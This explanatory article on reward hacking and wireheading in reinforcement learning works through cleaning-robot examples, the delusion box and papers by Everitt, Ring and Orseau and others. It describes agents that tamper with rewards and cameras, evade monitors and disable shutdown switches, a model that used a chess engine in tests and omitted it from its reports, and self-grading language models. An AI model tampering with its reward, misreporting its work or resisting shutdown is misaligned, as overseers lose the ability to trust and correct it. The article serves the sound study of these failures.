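# Reward tampering and wireheading: when an agent can exploit its own reward function

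## Reward, reward hacking, tampering and wireheading

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, usually called the agent, learns what to do from a numerical score called the reward. The agent acts and receives a reward, and over many rounds a learning algorithm shifts it towards the actions that brought higher rewards. The designer only has to specify how to score the task, not how to do it. This makes the method appealing but also vulnerable, because an agent can raise its reward without doing what the designer wanted to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking. In the extreme case, called wireheading, the agent takes control of the reward itself. The term came into the field from science fiction and, before that, from an experiment on rats.

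### States, actions and returns

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the world is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. This is the Markov property, and it means anything from the past that still matters must be part of the current state. Each state has a reward, which is a single number. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. It may specify one action for each state or assign probabilities to the possible actions. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over time. A standard agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over any randomness in the world and the policy.

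If the process has no fixed end, a plain sum of rewards can grow without limit, so theorists usually discount later rewards. They pick a number γ between 0 and 1 and multiply the reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, which makes the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. An agent with γ near 0 cares about little beyond the next step, and it gives later rewards more weight as γ approaches 1.

Suppose a cleaning robot works in a room with three patches of dirt. A camera on the robot photographs the whole floor, and a program compares each picture with the previous one and gives one point of reward for every patch that has disappeared from view. If the robot clears one patch per step, its rewards are 1, 1, 1 and then 0 forever. With γ = 0.9, its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

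A second policy clears the room the same way, then tips a little dirt out of the bin, sweeps it up, and repeats this forever. New patches of dirt carry no penalty, so from the fourth step on the rewards are 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on. That adds 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁶ + …, or about 3.45, and brings the return to 6.16. With γ = 0.5, the returns of the two policies are 1.75 and 1.83, so a robot that discounts future rewards more heavily gains only a little from spilling dirt. Return is the only standard the mathematics supplies for comparing the policies, so the one that spills dirt counts as better in both cases.

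### Signal, function and intention

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three meanings of "reward". The *reward signal*, which the paper calls the observed reward, is the number the agent receives at each step. The *implemented reward function* is the mechanism that turns information about the world into that number, typically a program running on a computer near the agent. The *intended reward* is what the designer would give if they could see and judge everything that matters to the task.

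In the robot's case, the reward signal is the stream of ones and zeros, and the reward function is the program that compares pictures. The intended reward is something like a point for dirt that leaves the floor and stays off it. It isn't stored in any machine, and quite possibly the designer never wrote it down, not realizing that it needed to be stated.

An ordinary MDP allows only one reward function. Everitt and colleagues observe that the framework relies on the assumption that the designer can assign a reward to each state so that maximising the rewards received amounts to doing the task. Reward hacking can happen when that assumption fails.

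The textbook picture also assumes that the agent and the environment are physically separate, and that the reward passes between them on a channel nobody can tamper with. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) calls models of this kind dualistic. But a real robot's camera, memory and scoring program are all objects in the world, and some of them are within reach of its own arm. The usual word for such an agent is "embedded".

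### The rats, and where the word came from

In 1953 James Olds, a psychologist with a new doctorate and almost no experience of brain surgery, joined Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University in Montreal to study the reticular formation, a region of the midbrain. Peter Milner, a graduate student, taught him how to implant an electrode, but the first one ended up in the forebrain, well forward of its target. Olds put the rat on a table top, switched the current on now and then, and noticed that the rat kept going back to the spot where it had last felt the current. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, credits the discovery to "a happy convergence of ineptitude and insight", having heard the story partly from Olds himself.

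*James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) quotes at length Olds's 1956 account of the rat in a large box returning to corner A. At first he and his colleagues took this for curiosity. The next day they gave the rat a small shock for every step towards corner B, and it was there within five minutes. They could steer it almost anywhere. Then they starved it for a day and put it in a T-shaped maze with food at the end of both arms and the current available halfway down one of them. The rat learned to go to the halfway point and stopped there, never going on to the food.

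*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the experiment that made this respectable. A rat in a Skinner box, a chamber with a lever, could press the lever to send current to an electrode in its brain, and it got no other reward for pressing. The following details come from a secondhand source, SimpleStudy's revision notes for school students, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*. The experiment used 15 male rats, with electrodes in different parts of the brain and stimulation of 0.5 to 5 volts. On each of two to four days, a rat had three hours with the current on and then half an hour with it off.

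Comparing the periods with the current on and off helps show whether the current caused the pressing, since a rat that pressed the lever out of restlessness should not stop when the current does. The experimenters divided the time into 30-second intervals and, as NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains, noted whether the rat had pressed at least once in each. Four rats had electrodes in the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain just above the hypothalamus. By SimpleStudy's figures, they responded in 75 to 92 per cent of the intervals with the current on and in 6 to 21 per cent with it off. A rat with its electrode in the corpus callosum responded in 6 per cent with it on and 3 per cent with it off. Two others, with electrodes in the medial geniculate, pressed in 21 to 31 per cent of the intervals with the current off and in none with it on, which suggests that the current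 was a punishment for them. Most sites had only one or two rats, but the difference in the septal group is large.

A score of "at least once in 30 seconds" does not measure how fast a rat was pressing. Olds writes that the first rat in the box took two to five minutes to learn and then pressed about once every five seconds. After half an hour the experimenter cut the current, and the rat tried the lever about seven times and went to sleep. Olds (1958) reports in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* that a rat with no current on its pedal stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly because the pedal lay in front of the only opening, and five times an hour or less after that. With a rewarding current, rats pressed 200 times an hour or more, and as many as 7,000 times an hour at the best sites, which were in the tegmentum.

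Writers on AI like this story and tend to tell the most extreme version of it. Everitt and colleagues, for example, say the rats of 1954 forgot to eat and sleep. The Skinner-box sessions could hardly have shown that, because they lasted three hours, the rats ate normally outside the box, and the first rat dozed off once the current stopped. The better evidence from those early months is the hungry rat that would not walk the rest of the way to its food, and the more extreme findings came from later work on self-stimulation. The experimenters also created the direct route to reward themselves, by opening the skull, running the wire and putting the lever where a rat would step on it. Their result shows what an animal does once such a route exists, not whether it would look for one.

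The word "wirehead" came from Larry Niven, whose 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy* is about the death of a man with a wire running to the pleasure centre of his brain. Niven's stories mention the rats to explain the idea, and the wireheads in them usually die of self-neglect. By the 2010s, Nick Bostrom, Roman Yampolskiy and other writers on AI risk were using "wireheading" for a machine that drives its own reward signal.

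### Gaming and tampering

*Reward hacking* is the broad term. It means getting a high reward signal in a way that fails the intended task, by whatever means.

The robot that spills dirt in order to sweep it up is hacking its reward through *reward gaming*, which means that it exploits a flaw in what the reward function rewards but leaves the function and its inputs alone. The camera shows the floor accurately, and the program gives a point whenever a patch of dirt disappears, exactly as its designer wrote it. Majha and colleagues give the classic example of a boat-racing game in which the agent learned to circle one spot, collecting the same reward over and over, instead of heading for the finish line.

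Now suppose the robot can hang a cloth over its camera. Three patches vanish from view, and it collects three points. It can then remove the cloth without losing points and put it back to collect three more. The reward program is still the one its designer wrote, but the images it receives no longer show the floor. This is *reward tampering*, specifically tampering with the reward function's inputs. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that stops driving after it finds a bug in its satellite receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination. The extreme case is the delusion box that Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described in 2011, a device that lets an agent control everything that reaches its reward function.

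In the last variant, the robot tampers with the reward function by getting into its own memory and writing 100 where the program stores its result. Everitt and colleagues count changes to the program's code, changes to its output, and interference with the people who are supposed to correct it as this kind of tampering. Designers often train a reward function on human judgements or update it after the agent has started work, so a robot that blocked or forged an update from its owner would also be tampering. An agent might also be able to reach the code from inside its task. For example, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves, and a capable enough agent could use it to set the score directly.

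*Wireheading*, in the strict sense, is taking direct control of one's own reward signal. It covers the robot that overwrites its score but not the one with the cloth. Usage varies, however. Majha and colleagues apply the word to any corruption of the agent's internal structure that brings maximal reward without achieving the designer's goal, and they list six places where it can happen. The agent can overwrite the reward itself or replace the reward function so that every state earns the maximum. It can overwrite what its sensors report or change how they turn the world into a report. If the reward depends on what the agent believes about the room instead of what it sees, the agent can edit the belief or the routine that forms beliefs.

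The strict sense deserves its own word. A robot with a cloth still gets its points from the picture program and can never collect more than three per covering, because there were only three patches to hide, but a robot that writes its own score has no such limit. Majha and colleagues illustrate this with AIXIjs, an existing simulation platform, using a grid in which one tile replaces the agent's reward with the largest whole number the software can safely handle, roughly 10¹⁶. An agent that planned far enough ahead went to the tile every time.

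### Where the definitions give way

Everitt and colleagues show that looking at what the agent did is not quite enough to make these distinctions. If the robot's situation is written as a bare MDP, a table of states, actions, probabilities and rewards, one row will list an action that takes the robot from a given state to one worth 100 points. That row could describe a robot that has broken into its own memory or one that has found a very dirty cupboard, and nothing in the table distinguishes the two.

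Whether an agent is tampering depends on two things the designer has to specify: which part of the world counts as the implemented reward function, and what influence on it is allowed. Everitt and colleagues describe the second as the conditions under which the designer expects the implemented function to match the intended one. These would normally include that the agent leaves the source code alone and does not dodge corrections. Tampering then means influencing the function by breaking one of these conditions. Tampering is still real, just as theft is real even though whether a man carrying a television out of a house is stealing it can't be determined from a full physical description of the scene.

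The definition of input tampering depends even more on the designer. Everitt and colleagues base it on the features of the world that matter to the task, here the dirt on the floor. In their definition, an agent tampers when it pushes the relation between those features and its input outside the intended range of variation. Breaking the relation between the world and the camera's picture would not work as a definition, because a camera with a cloth in front of it still gives an accurate picture of the cloth. Some variation has to be allowed, because any robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows. But a robot that turns to face the wall and stays there hides the dirt from its camera as completely as the cloth does, using a movement it makes routinely. Whether that is tampering depends on the range the designer specified, and most designers will not have specified one.

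Majha and colleagues try another way in, through behaviour. They compare the embedded agent with an imaginary twin that has no access to its own internal parts; if the two act differently, the agent is vulnerable to wireheading. For the robot that edits its memory this works nicely. Lock the memory, and if the robot goes back to sweeping, the memory was what it was after. The comparison does without the designer's intentions, but not without a list of which parts are internal, and so the question of where to draw the line comes back. (Is the front of the lens an internal part?)

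Everitt and colleagues do not apply their own distinction between gaming and tampering consistently. They say early on that reward tampering excludes gaming, but later in the same paper they describe input tampering as a kind of gaming in which a doctored input fools the reward function. Both descriptions are natural. The cloth over the camera counts as gaming because the reward function rewards the wrong thing, as it does with the spilled dirt, but it is also tampering because the agent has sabotaged the camera. Skalse and colleagues (2022), whose *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* formally defines the broad term, call the line between gaming and tampering imprecise, and on this evidence they are right. It is tidier to count every interference with the inputs as tampering and keep "gaming" for cases where the inputs are sound, but that is a choice of terminology.

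Majha and colleagues go further and conjecture that all misalignment, which they define as any divergence between the goals of an agent and those of its designer, is either wireheading or specification gaming (their name for exploiting flaws in the design of the reward function). For reward hacking, something close to this is true by definition, because an agent that gets its reward illegitimately either has or hasn't interfered with the reward function or its inputs. For misalignment in general, the conjecture looks too strong, because it assumes that the agent is pursuing reward. A cleaning robot trained in houses where all the dirt was on carpets might go looking for carpets when placed in a tiled kitchen. It would collect hardly any reward, legitimately or not, and still fail to do what its owner wants. Everitt and colleagues are more careful, limiting their analysis to whether the training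 process rewards the right thing and setting aside the separate problem of a trained system that ends up with aims of its own.

A small experiment from November 2026 shows how much can depend on stating what is allowed. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test by Dean Valentine on Astra, an OpenAI model. The instructions told the model that it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess against the best chess algorithms, and that only a win would score. Astra used a chess engine, a program that finds strong moves, in all 20 games. It won 19 and drew one, and its final reports never mentioned the engine.

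This looks like cheating, but Hoang was less sure, because a model trained to use tools could reasonably take "your ability" to include them. Hoang therefore added a linked file that defined one's own ability as what one can work out from one's own knowledge and reasoning. The file did not forbid using the engine. After reading it, Astra played all five games without the engine and lost them all. Simply telling the model that the test was of its "own reasoning" reduced engine use to one game in ten.

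The numbers are small, and Hoang found the short wordings by trying 41 versions and keeping the best, though the final counts come from fresh games. A commenter, Brendan Long, raised the better objection that a working wording is not much comfort if one has to discover it after the fact. The silence about the engine is also still hard to reconcile with the innocent reading. But the scoring was the same throughout, so the incentive to use the engine was too. A system that simply did whatever scored highest would have kept using it under the new wording, whereas Astra gave up almost certain wins for almost certain zeros.

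Borrowing moves from an engine changes neither the scoring nor its inputs, so if it was hacking, it was gaming. We can't tell whether it was hacking from the games alone, because that depends on the intended task, which the first set of instructions left open.

So the line between gaming and tampering is relative to a designer's statement of what the reward function is and which influences on it are legitimate. Given such a statement, though, the distinction does real work, because the two call for different repairs. Suppose the robot's designer notices the spilling and amends the program, so that it now deducts a point for every patch that appears as well as paying one for every patch that goes. With γ = 0.9, and supposing that the robot needs two steps to get into its memory, the returns are these:

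| What the robot does | Original program | Amended program |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans three patches and stops | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Cleans, then spills and sweeps for ever | 6.16 | 2.33 |
| Covers the camera (under the original program, again and again; under the amended one, once) | 15.79 | 3.00 |
| Writes 100 into its score at every step | 810 | 810 |

The amendment fixes the gaming, since spilling now does worse than doing the task as intended. Covering the camera with the cloth still comes out slightly ahead, because the robot collects all three points at the first step instead of earning them over three steps. Everitt and colleagues note that a reward function with access to the whole history of the agent's actions could in principle reward only the right sequence of them, so a robot that reached for the cloth would get nothing. They also note that this would not work for the bottom row, because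 once the robot has replaced the original function, that function no longer affects what the robot receives, however well its designer wrote it.

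## When tampering with the reward pays

The robot that writes 100 into its own score earns 810, while the robot that cleans the floor and stops earns 2.71. These figures assume that tampering takes only two steps and cannot fail, and that nobody comes to switch the robot off. To see when tampering yields more reward in general, we can start with an ideal agent, which correctly estimates the expected return of every policy and always picks the policy with the highest. The systems people train may never find the exploit, or may not pursue reward at all.

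An agent can tamper with its reward only if it acts in the same world in which that reward is computed. Everitt and colleagues therefore model an agent that learns while it acts and has its reward program within reach. A robot that learns from a fixed archive of old rewards cannot tamper with its reward while it learns, although they expect many of their results to carry over in some form.

### A reward function with a setting

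In an ordinary MDP the reward function is fixed, and the agent can only influence the state. Everitt and colleagues add a parameter, Θ (theta), for the current setting of the implemented reward function. The reward signal at time t is then R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world, and the intended reward is R(Sₜ; Θ\*), where Θ\* is the setting the designer has in mind. Θ may change from one step to the next, with probabilities that depend on its current value and the state. They also depend on Θ\*, which lets a user correct a bad setting, and on the agent's action, which lets the agent interfere.

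They draw this as a causal influence diagram, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else, with an arrow from each thing to whatever it can affect. Two routes lead from the first action to the next reward:

- action → state → reward
- action → Θ → reward

A robot on the upper route earns points by cleaning the floor, while one on the lower route leaves the floor alone and changes what earns points. The user benefits from a clean floor but almost never from the value of Θ, so the designer wants the agent to use only the upper route.

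Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an instrumental goal if it can bring about an event that in turn raises its observed reward. Under this definition, the causal diagram can rule out an incentive to tamper but can't establish one. If no chain of arrows runs from the agent's action through Θ to a reward, changing Θ can't raise the reward, so the agent has no incentive to change it. If there is such a chain, changing Θ may still not help. The diagram leaves out the probabilities behind each circle and diamond, and these may not depend on every incoming arrow. Even if changing Θ does affect the reward, every setting within the agent's reach may give less reward than the present one, or the reward function may already give the maximum in every state. Everitt and colleagues therefore conclude only that a standard agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper.

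A designer can show that an agent is safe by pointing to a missing arrow, but showing that tampering benefits the agent requires numbers.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues test the model on a small grid, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its task is to bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. In the basic version, the agent's reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there.

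The board includes the reward function, so the agent can tamper with it. Two tiles each hold a parameter, one for rocks and one for diamonds, set to either +1 or −1. The reward is the diamond parameter times the number of diamonds in the goal area, plus the rock parameter times the number of rocks there. When the agent stands on a parameter's tile, that parameter's sign flips. Another tile represents the user, and visiting it sets both parameters to the designer's intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The initial settings are wrong and reward rocks instead of diamonds. The designer relies on the agent to visit the user tile, which corrects them, and to stay off the parameter tiles.

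Suppose one diamond and one rock lie in the goal area. Their rewards cancel out under both the user's settings and the mistaken ones, so the agent gets nothing. With both parameters at +1, it gets a reward of 2 per step. The best policy for an agent that maximises its reward signal is therefore to set both parameters to +1 and collect both rocks and diamonds. It also has reason to avoid the user afterwards, since a visit would reset the rock parameter to −1. An agent that never touches a parameter tile but detours around the user to keep getting reward from rocks is also tampering, because the designer was relying on that visit to correct the parameter.

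In a second grid, the agent can't alter the reward function but can tamper with the function's inputs. The agent and the function both receive a view of only the four tiles above and to the right of the agent, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest view of the goal area. One special tile adds a fake diamond to the view and another adds a fake rock. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to pictures that the agent tapes to its camera lens, and the fakes move with the agent. Four fakes fill the view, and trying to add a fifth clears them all. The agent gets the highest reward by visiting the fake-diamond tile until all four visible tiles show a diamond and then going to look at the goal area, without having to move the one real diamond.

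Without tampering, the agent can solve this grid in a few moves by stepping up, walking right to push the diamond into the goal area, and stopping. Filling the view with fakes takes longer and might not be worthwhile in an episode of half a dozen steps. Whether it is depends on how long the agent can keep collecting reward and how much weight it gives to later rewards. The diagram shows neither.

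### Where tampering always wins

Under some conditions nobody has to weigh anything up. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, consider an agent whose reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on what it observes. The observation depends on the new state of the world and possibly on the action directly. They call an action task-focused if it affects the observation only by way of the state. Then they assume the following:

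- In every state, a certain tampering action has an expected reward of 1, the maximum.
- No task-focused action has an expected reward above some limit r, and r is less than 1.
- The tampering action is available in every state.

Tampering is therefore strictly better than any task-focused action in every state and for every discount factor 0 ≤ γ < 1.

An agent that tampers at every step has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + ⋯, which is 1/(1 − γ). No reward exceeds 1, so no policy can do better. If the agent instead takes one honest step and then acts optimally, it gets at most r for that step and at most 1/(1 − γ), discounted once, from the next step on. Its return is therefore at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Since 1/(1 − γ) equals 1 + γ/(1 − γ), tampering at every step returns at least 1 − r more, which is greater than zero.

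The terms in γ cancel, so an agent tampers whether it cares about only the next step or the next million. If honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step, the agent gets 0.4 less on each honest step than it would by tampering.

The argument requires r to be strictly less than 1. If honest work could also earn 1 a step, the two would tie, and the agent would have no reason to prefer tampering. Tampering doesn't have to earn the maximum, since 0.8 a step would still beat honest work at 0.6, provided no other option earned more. The argument depends most on the assumption that tampering is available in every state. Under that assumption, the agent doesn't have to break in first, and nothing that happens while it tampers can take the option away, including an owner trying to shut it down.

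Africa and Ting describe a case that fits these assumptions very well, and they tested it on two small language models. A model answers a question, grades its own answer between 0 and 1, and receives the grade as its reward. Since it can grade any answer 1, it maximizes its reward by always doing so, even if its answers are nonsense.

The cleaning robot's cloth fits the definition less well. A cloth over the camera is part of the state of the room and affects the picture only through that state, so the definition, taken literally, makes covering the camera a task-focused action. Everitt and colleagues avoid this difficulty by representing the relation between the world and the reward function's input as a separate variable from the features that matter to the task.

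### What a break-in is worth

Now suppose the agent must spend d steps earning no reward before it can tamper, for example while it looks for a password or climbs up to a camera. Honest work gives a reward of 0.6 per step, tampering gives 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Honest work forever is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Tampering forever would be worth 10 if it started immediately, but the delay reduces this to 10 × 0.9ᵈ. Tampering is therefore still the better choice after a delay of four steps, when it is worth 6.56, but not after five, when it is worth 5.90.

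Tampering after d steps without reward is worth more than honest work when γᵈ is larger than the honest reward divided by the reward for tampering. With γ = 0.99, honest work is worth 60, and tampering after 50 steps without reward is worth 60.5. If tampering takes one more step to prepare, honest work is worth more. The table gives the largest number of steps without reward for which tampering is still worth more, if it then brings a reward of 1 per step.

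| Honest reward per step | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11 | 119 | 1,203 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 50 | 510 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 5 | 51 |

Each nine added to the discount factor, as in going from 0.99 to 0.999, lengthens the delay at which tampering is still worthwhile about tenfold. This is worrying because long-term planning is much of what makes an agent useful, and a robot patient enough to plan a week of cleaning is also patient enough to spend a week working toward tampering with its reward.

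The bottom row looks more encouraging because the table caps the reward for tampering at 1, which leaves little to gain for an agent that already earns 0.95. But an agent that writes its own score may face no such cap. If it can write 100, then with γ = 0.9 and honest work at 0.6, tampering is worthwhile even if it takes up to 48 steps, compared with four under the cap. If it can write 10¹⁶, the limit is about 350 steps.

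The table also assumes that the agent receives no reward while it prepares. This lost reward deters it, rather than the delay itself. If the robot can guess passwords between patches of dirt without cleaning more slowly, it loses no reward, so a delay of any length is worthwhile.

Some agents plan a fixed number of steps ahead instead of discounting smoothly. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) built one of these for the AIXIjs maze with the reward-replacing tile. It was a simplified version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computable world it might be in and gives the simpler ones more weight, whereas the simplified agent considered far fewer worlds and planned six steps ahead. At first it searched for a tile that dispensed ordinary rewards, as intended, but as soon as the reward-replacing tile was within six steps, it dropped the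 search and went straight there. The demonstration is weak evidence that agents find such exploits, since Aslanides built the tile for the purpose, but it shows that a limited planner can look well behaved only because the exploit is still out of range.

### The risk of shutdown

An agent may be able to tamper at once but run a risk that someone notices and turns it off. Let the risk be p at every step, and suppose that the agent gets nothing after a shutdown. The value V of tampering is then 1 for the present step plus, if the agent is still running, the discounted value of carrying on:

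V = 1 + 0.9 × (1 − p) × V

This gives V = 1/(1 − 0.9(1 − p)), which equals 6, the value of honest work, when p is about 7.4 per cent. If p is lower, tampering is worth more than honest work. The risk applies at every step, so an agent that tampered at the 7.4 per cent threshold would more likely than not be switched off within ten steps.

A more patient agent will put more effort into a break-in but will accept less risk per step, because it has a longer future to lose. With γ = 0.99, the highest acceptable risk falls to about 0.67 per cent a step. If the agent instead faces the risk only once, during the break-in, patience doesn't matter. A reward of 10 with probability 1 − q has a higher expected value than a certain 6 as long as q is below 40 per cent, whatever the value of γ.

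All this depends on death counting as a reward of 0. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define an agent's death as the point after which it observes nothing and does nothing. They prove that for an agent that maximises expected reward, death is equivalent to a permanent state in which every reward is 0. An agent that knows how its world works will therefore try to avoid dying if ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, but will try to die if they are all lowered by 1, so that they lie between −1 and 0. Adding the same amount to every reward normally leaves an agent's preferences unchanged, but here it can reverse them because the reward for death stays at 0.

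The same shift removes the deterrent in the example. Honest work now gives a reward of −0.4 per step, for a total value of −4. Tampering and being off both give 0, so the robot loses nothing if it is shut down for tampering, and tampering beats honest work even when shutdown is certain. A designer who adds a small penalty for every step to make the robot hurry may create this problem without noticing.

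Martin and colleagues also show that AIXI's estimate of the probability of dying on the course it is following tends to 0, whatever the true probability, because it only sees evidence from times when it survived. It may still expect death from actions it hasn't tried. A threat of shutdown might therefore keep deterring an agent that had never tampered but stop deterring one that had been tampering for some time, even if tampering had carried a 5 per cent risk of shutdown at each step.

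Designers can also impose a penalty. If a monitor catches the agent with probability q and deducts c points when it does, tampering brings an average of 1 − qc a step, which is more than the agent earns without tampering as long as qc is below 0.4. A two-point penalty is therefore enough only if the monitor catches at least one attempt in five. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses similar arrangements, in which an AI agent earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor detects that it has broken a safety rule. Baum argues that when breaking the rules still earns more on average, optimising for reward can favour treating them as obstacles to get round rather than as evidence of what the designers wanted. More training can then make things worse, because the agent gets better at evading the monitor,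 so q falls while c stays the same. Raising q again helps for a while, but Baum expects a repeated cycle of evasion and improved monitoring, in which even one failure to catch the agent might be too many.

To work against wireheading in the strict sense, a penalty must also take effect before the agent overwrites its reward program, because the overwritten program won't deduct anything. After that, the only remedies are to shut the agent down or restore the program.

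### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked whether agents with aims other than maximising a reward signal would tamper too. They modelled four ideal agents on AIXI and gave each a delusion box, through which all its observations pass. The box runs a program that the agent supplies as part of every action. At first, the program passes everything on unchanged.

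The reward-maximising agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Ring and Orseau work out how sure it must be that the box exists before it will do this. Suppose the agent gives the box a probability P of existing and expects to earn a reward of r̄ without using it. Its expected reward is at least P if it uses the box and at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) if it doesn't. The second figure is an upper limit because it assumes that the agent earns the maximum reward in any world that has no box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not before. With r̄ = 0.6, that threshold is about 71 per cent.

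An agent that can try the box once and go back to work if nothing happens needs much less confidence that tampering will work. With γ = 0.9, a failed attempt loses one step's reward, 0.6, while a successful one raises the agent's return from 6 to 10. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 13 per cent, or about 1.5 per cent with γ = 0.99. An ideal reward-maximiser would therefore look for ways to tamper before it had proof that it could.

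The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal. It gets a single point when its observations first show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the point's value. It uses the box to produce the shortest series of observations that would count as success. If faking success takes three steps and reaching the goal takes ten, the box is worth using when the probability that it works exceeds 2⁻⁷, or 1 in 128. The agent has no reason to use the box if it could actually reach the goal just as quickly.

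The prediction-seeking agent gets a point each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It therefore programs the box to produce perfectly regular observations, which are easier to predict than the world. It can do this before it understands the world. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent makes fewer mistakes learning that its world contains a box than learning which world it is in, and it starts using the box as soon as it judges that one more likely than not exists.

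Only the knowledge-seeking agent, in its ideal form, will not use the box consistently. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its world as it can, but the box cuts it off from the observations it could learn from, and it can learn nothing about the outside world from its own program.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a generally intelligent machine. That seems too generous, because an agent that doesn't tamper may still not do anything its designer wants. For example, a cleaning robot that only seeks knowledge has no particular reason to remove the dirt it studies. Their model also assumes that the world is a deterministic program, so anything surprising is informative. When Aslanides tested knowledge-seeking agents in a world with a source of random noise, two designs that sought out unpredictable observations got stuck on the noise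 and stopped exploring. A third, which measured how much its beliefs changed, explored normally.

Wireheading is a little odd as a name for all of this. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, points out that the comparison with the rats of 1954 is exact for the reward-maximising agent, with the box in place of the lever and the wire. Agents without a reward signal have nothing that corresponds so precisely to the wire, but Hibbard still thinks the box is a natural way to extend the idea to them. Hibbard has also proposed agents that would leave the box alone because their aims refer to a model of the world. The argument about reward-maximisers is older than the box. According to LessWrong's *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel.

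### Agents that can die

An agent has nothing to lose with the box as described, so Ring and Orseau put the agent's code into the world, where other things can read and rewrite it. For comparison, they add a survival agent, which gets one point for each step at which its code is still the original and zero otherwise.

They then look at a simple case in which only two programs are possible, the reward-maximising agent and a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the box to report a reward of 0. If the reward-maximiser is acting optimally, it has set the box to report 1. It therefore receives 1 exactly when its code is intact, which is the survival agent's utility function, so the two agents behave in the same way if they have the same horizon. Once the reward-maximiser has secured the maximum reward, it can only improve how long it keeps receiving it.

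In the shutdown example, with γ = 0.9 and a 7.4 per cent risk of shutdown at each step, tampering is worth 6. If the agent can reduce the risk to 1 per cent, by hiding or by disabling the switch, tampering is worth 9.17. The difference is more than the reward from five steps of honest work, and the agent gains even if it must first spend up to four steps without reward to reduce the risk. This incentive to avoid shutdown is the main reason why tampering worries people who would not otherwise mind a machine manipulating its own reward.

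Ring and Orseau present their results as statements with supporting arguments, only some of which are proofs. The exact equivalence holds for an agent that already knows its world, in a case they chose for its simplicity. It holds because only the loss of the agent's code can lower its reward, which seems likely to be true more widely.

An agent that aims to survive may not explore much. Ring and Orseau describe a world that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever it takes a certain action, and then restores it. Once the survival agent thinks this world is likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it will never find out if the danger has passed.

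Mortality makes tampering harder for the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, because they have to alter their observations to do it. The goal-seeker might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating before it enters the box. Or it might pursue its goal in the real world, if that is not too dangerous. The prediction-seeker has to learn about the world to live longer, but it loses points when learning exposes it to things it did not predict. The knowledge-seeker also protects its code, since it must stay intelligent to learn. But it gets no reward for staying intact in itself, so it does not turn into a survival agent.

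### Tampering and the need to see

This suggests a check on tampering. An agent that falsifies its own observations can't detect approaching threats, so perhaps it will keep those observations accurate to protect its reward.

The diagrams of Everitt and colleagues show where this applies. When the agent and the reward function share a camera, the agent has a reason to fake the picture, because it feeds directly into the reward program, but also a reason to keep it accurate, because the agent uses it to choose its next action. They accept that needing an accurate picture somewhat weakens the incentive to tamper. If the reward program has its own camera, only the reason to fake its picture remains, and the robot can hang a cloth over that camera while watching the door with the other.

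The reward-maximiser in the delusion box needs to falsify only the number that reports its reward and can let everything else through, so it escapes the objection. In comparing it with the survival agent, Ring and Orseau liken the reward-maximiser's use of the box to human drug use, except that the agent loses neither its reason nor its view of the world. The objection applies strongly to the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, which have to blind themselves.

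The objection is strongest when the robot puts a cloth over a shared camera, but even there the need to see only reduces the gain from tampering. Suppose the robot earns 1 a step behind the cloth but has to lift it at every tenth step to look around, and earns nothing on that step. With γ = 0.9, this is worth 9.4, compared with 10 if it never looked and 6 for honest work. If it never looks and the blindness raises its risk of shutdown, the earlier calculation shows that tampering is still at least as good as honest work for any risk up to 7.4 per cent a step. The need to see protects the reward function only where a blind agent would get into trouble quickly and occasional glances would not be enough to prevent it.

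It gives no protection against a robot that writes its own score, since doing so leaves the camera untouched. Whether such a robot keeps paying attention depends on whether anything can still take its reward away. Nothing could in the maze that Aslanides built. Once the agent reached the tile, every observation came with the largest possible reward whatever it did, so it no longer had an incentive to do anything useful.

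## Constant and vacuous reward functions

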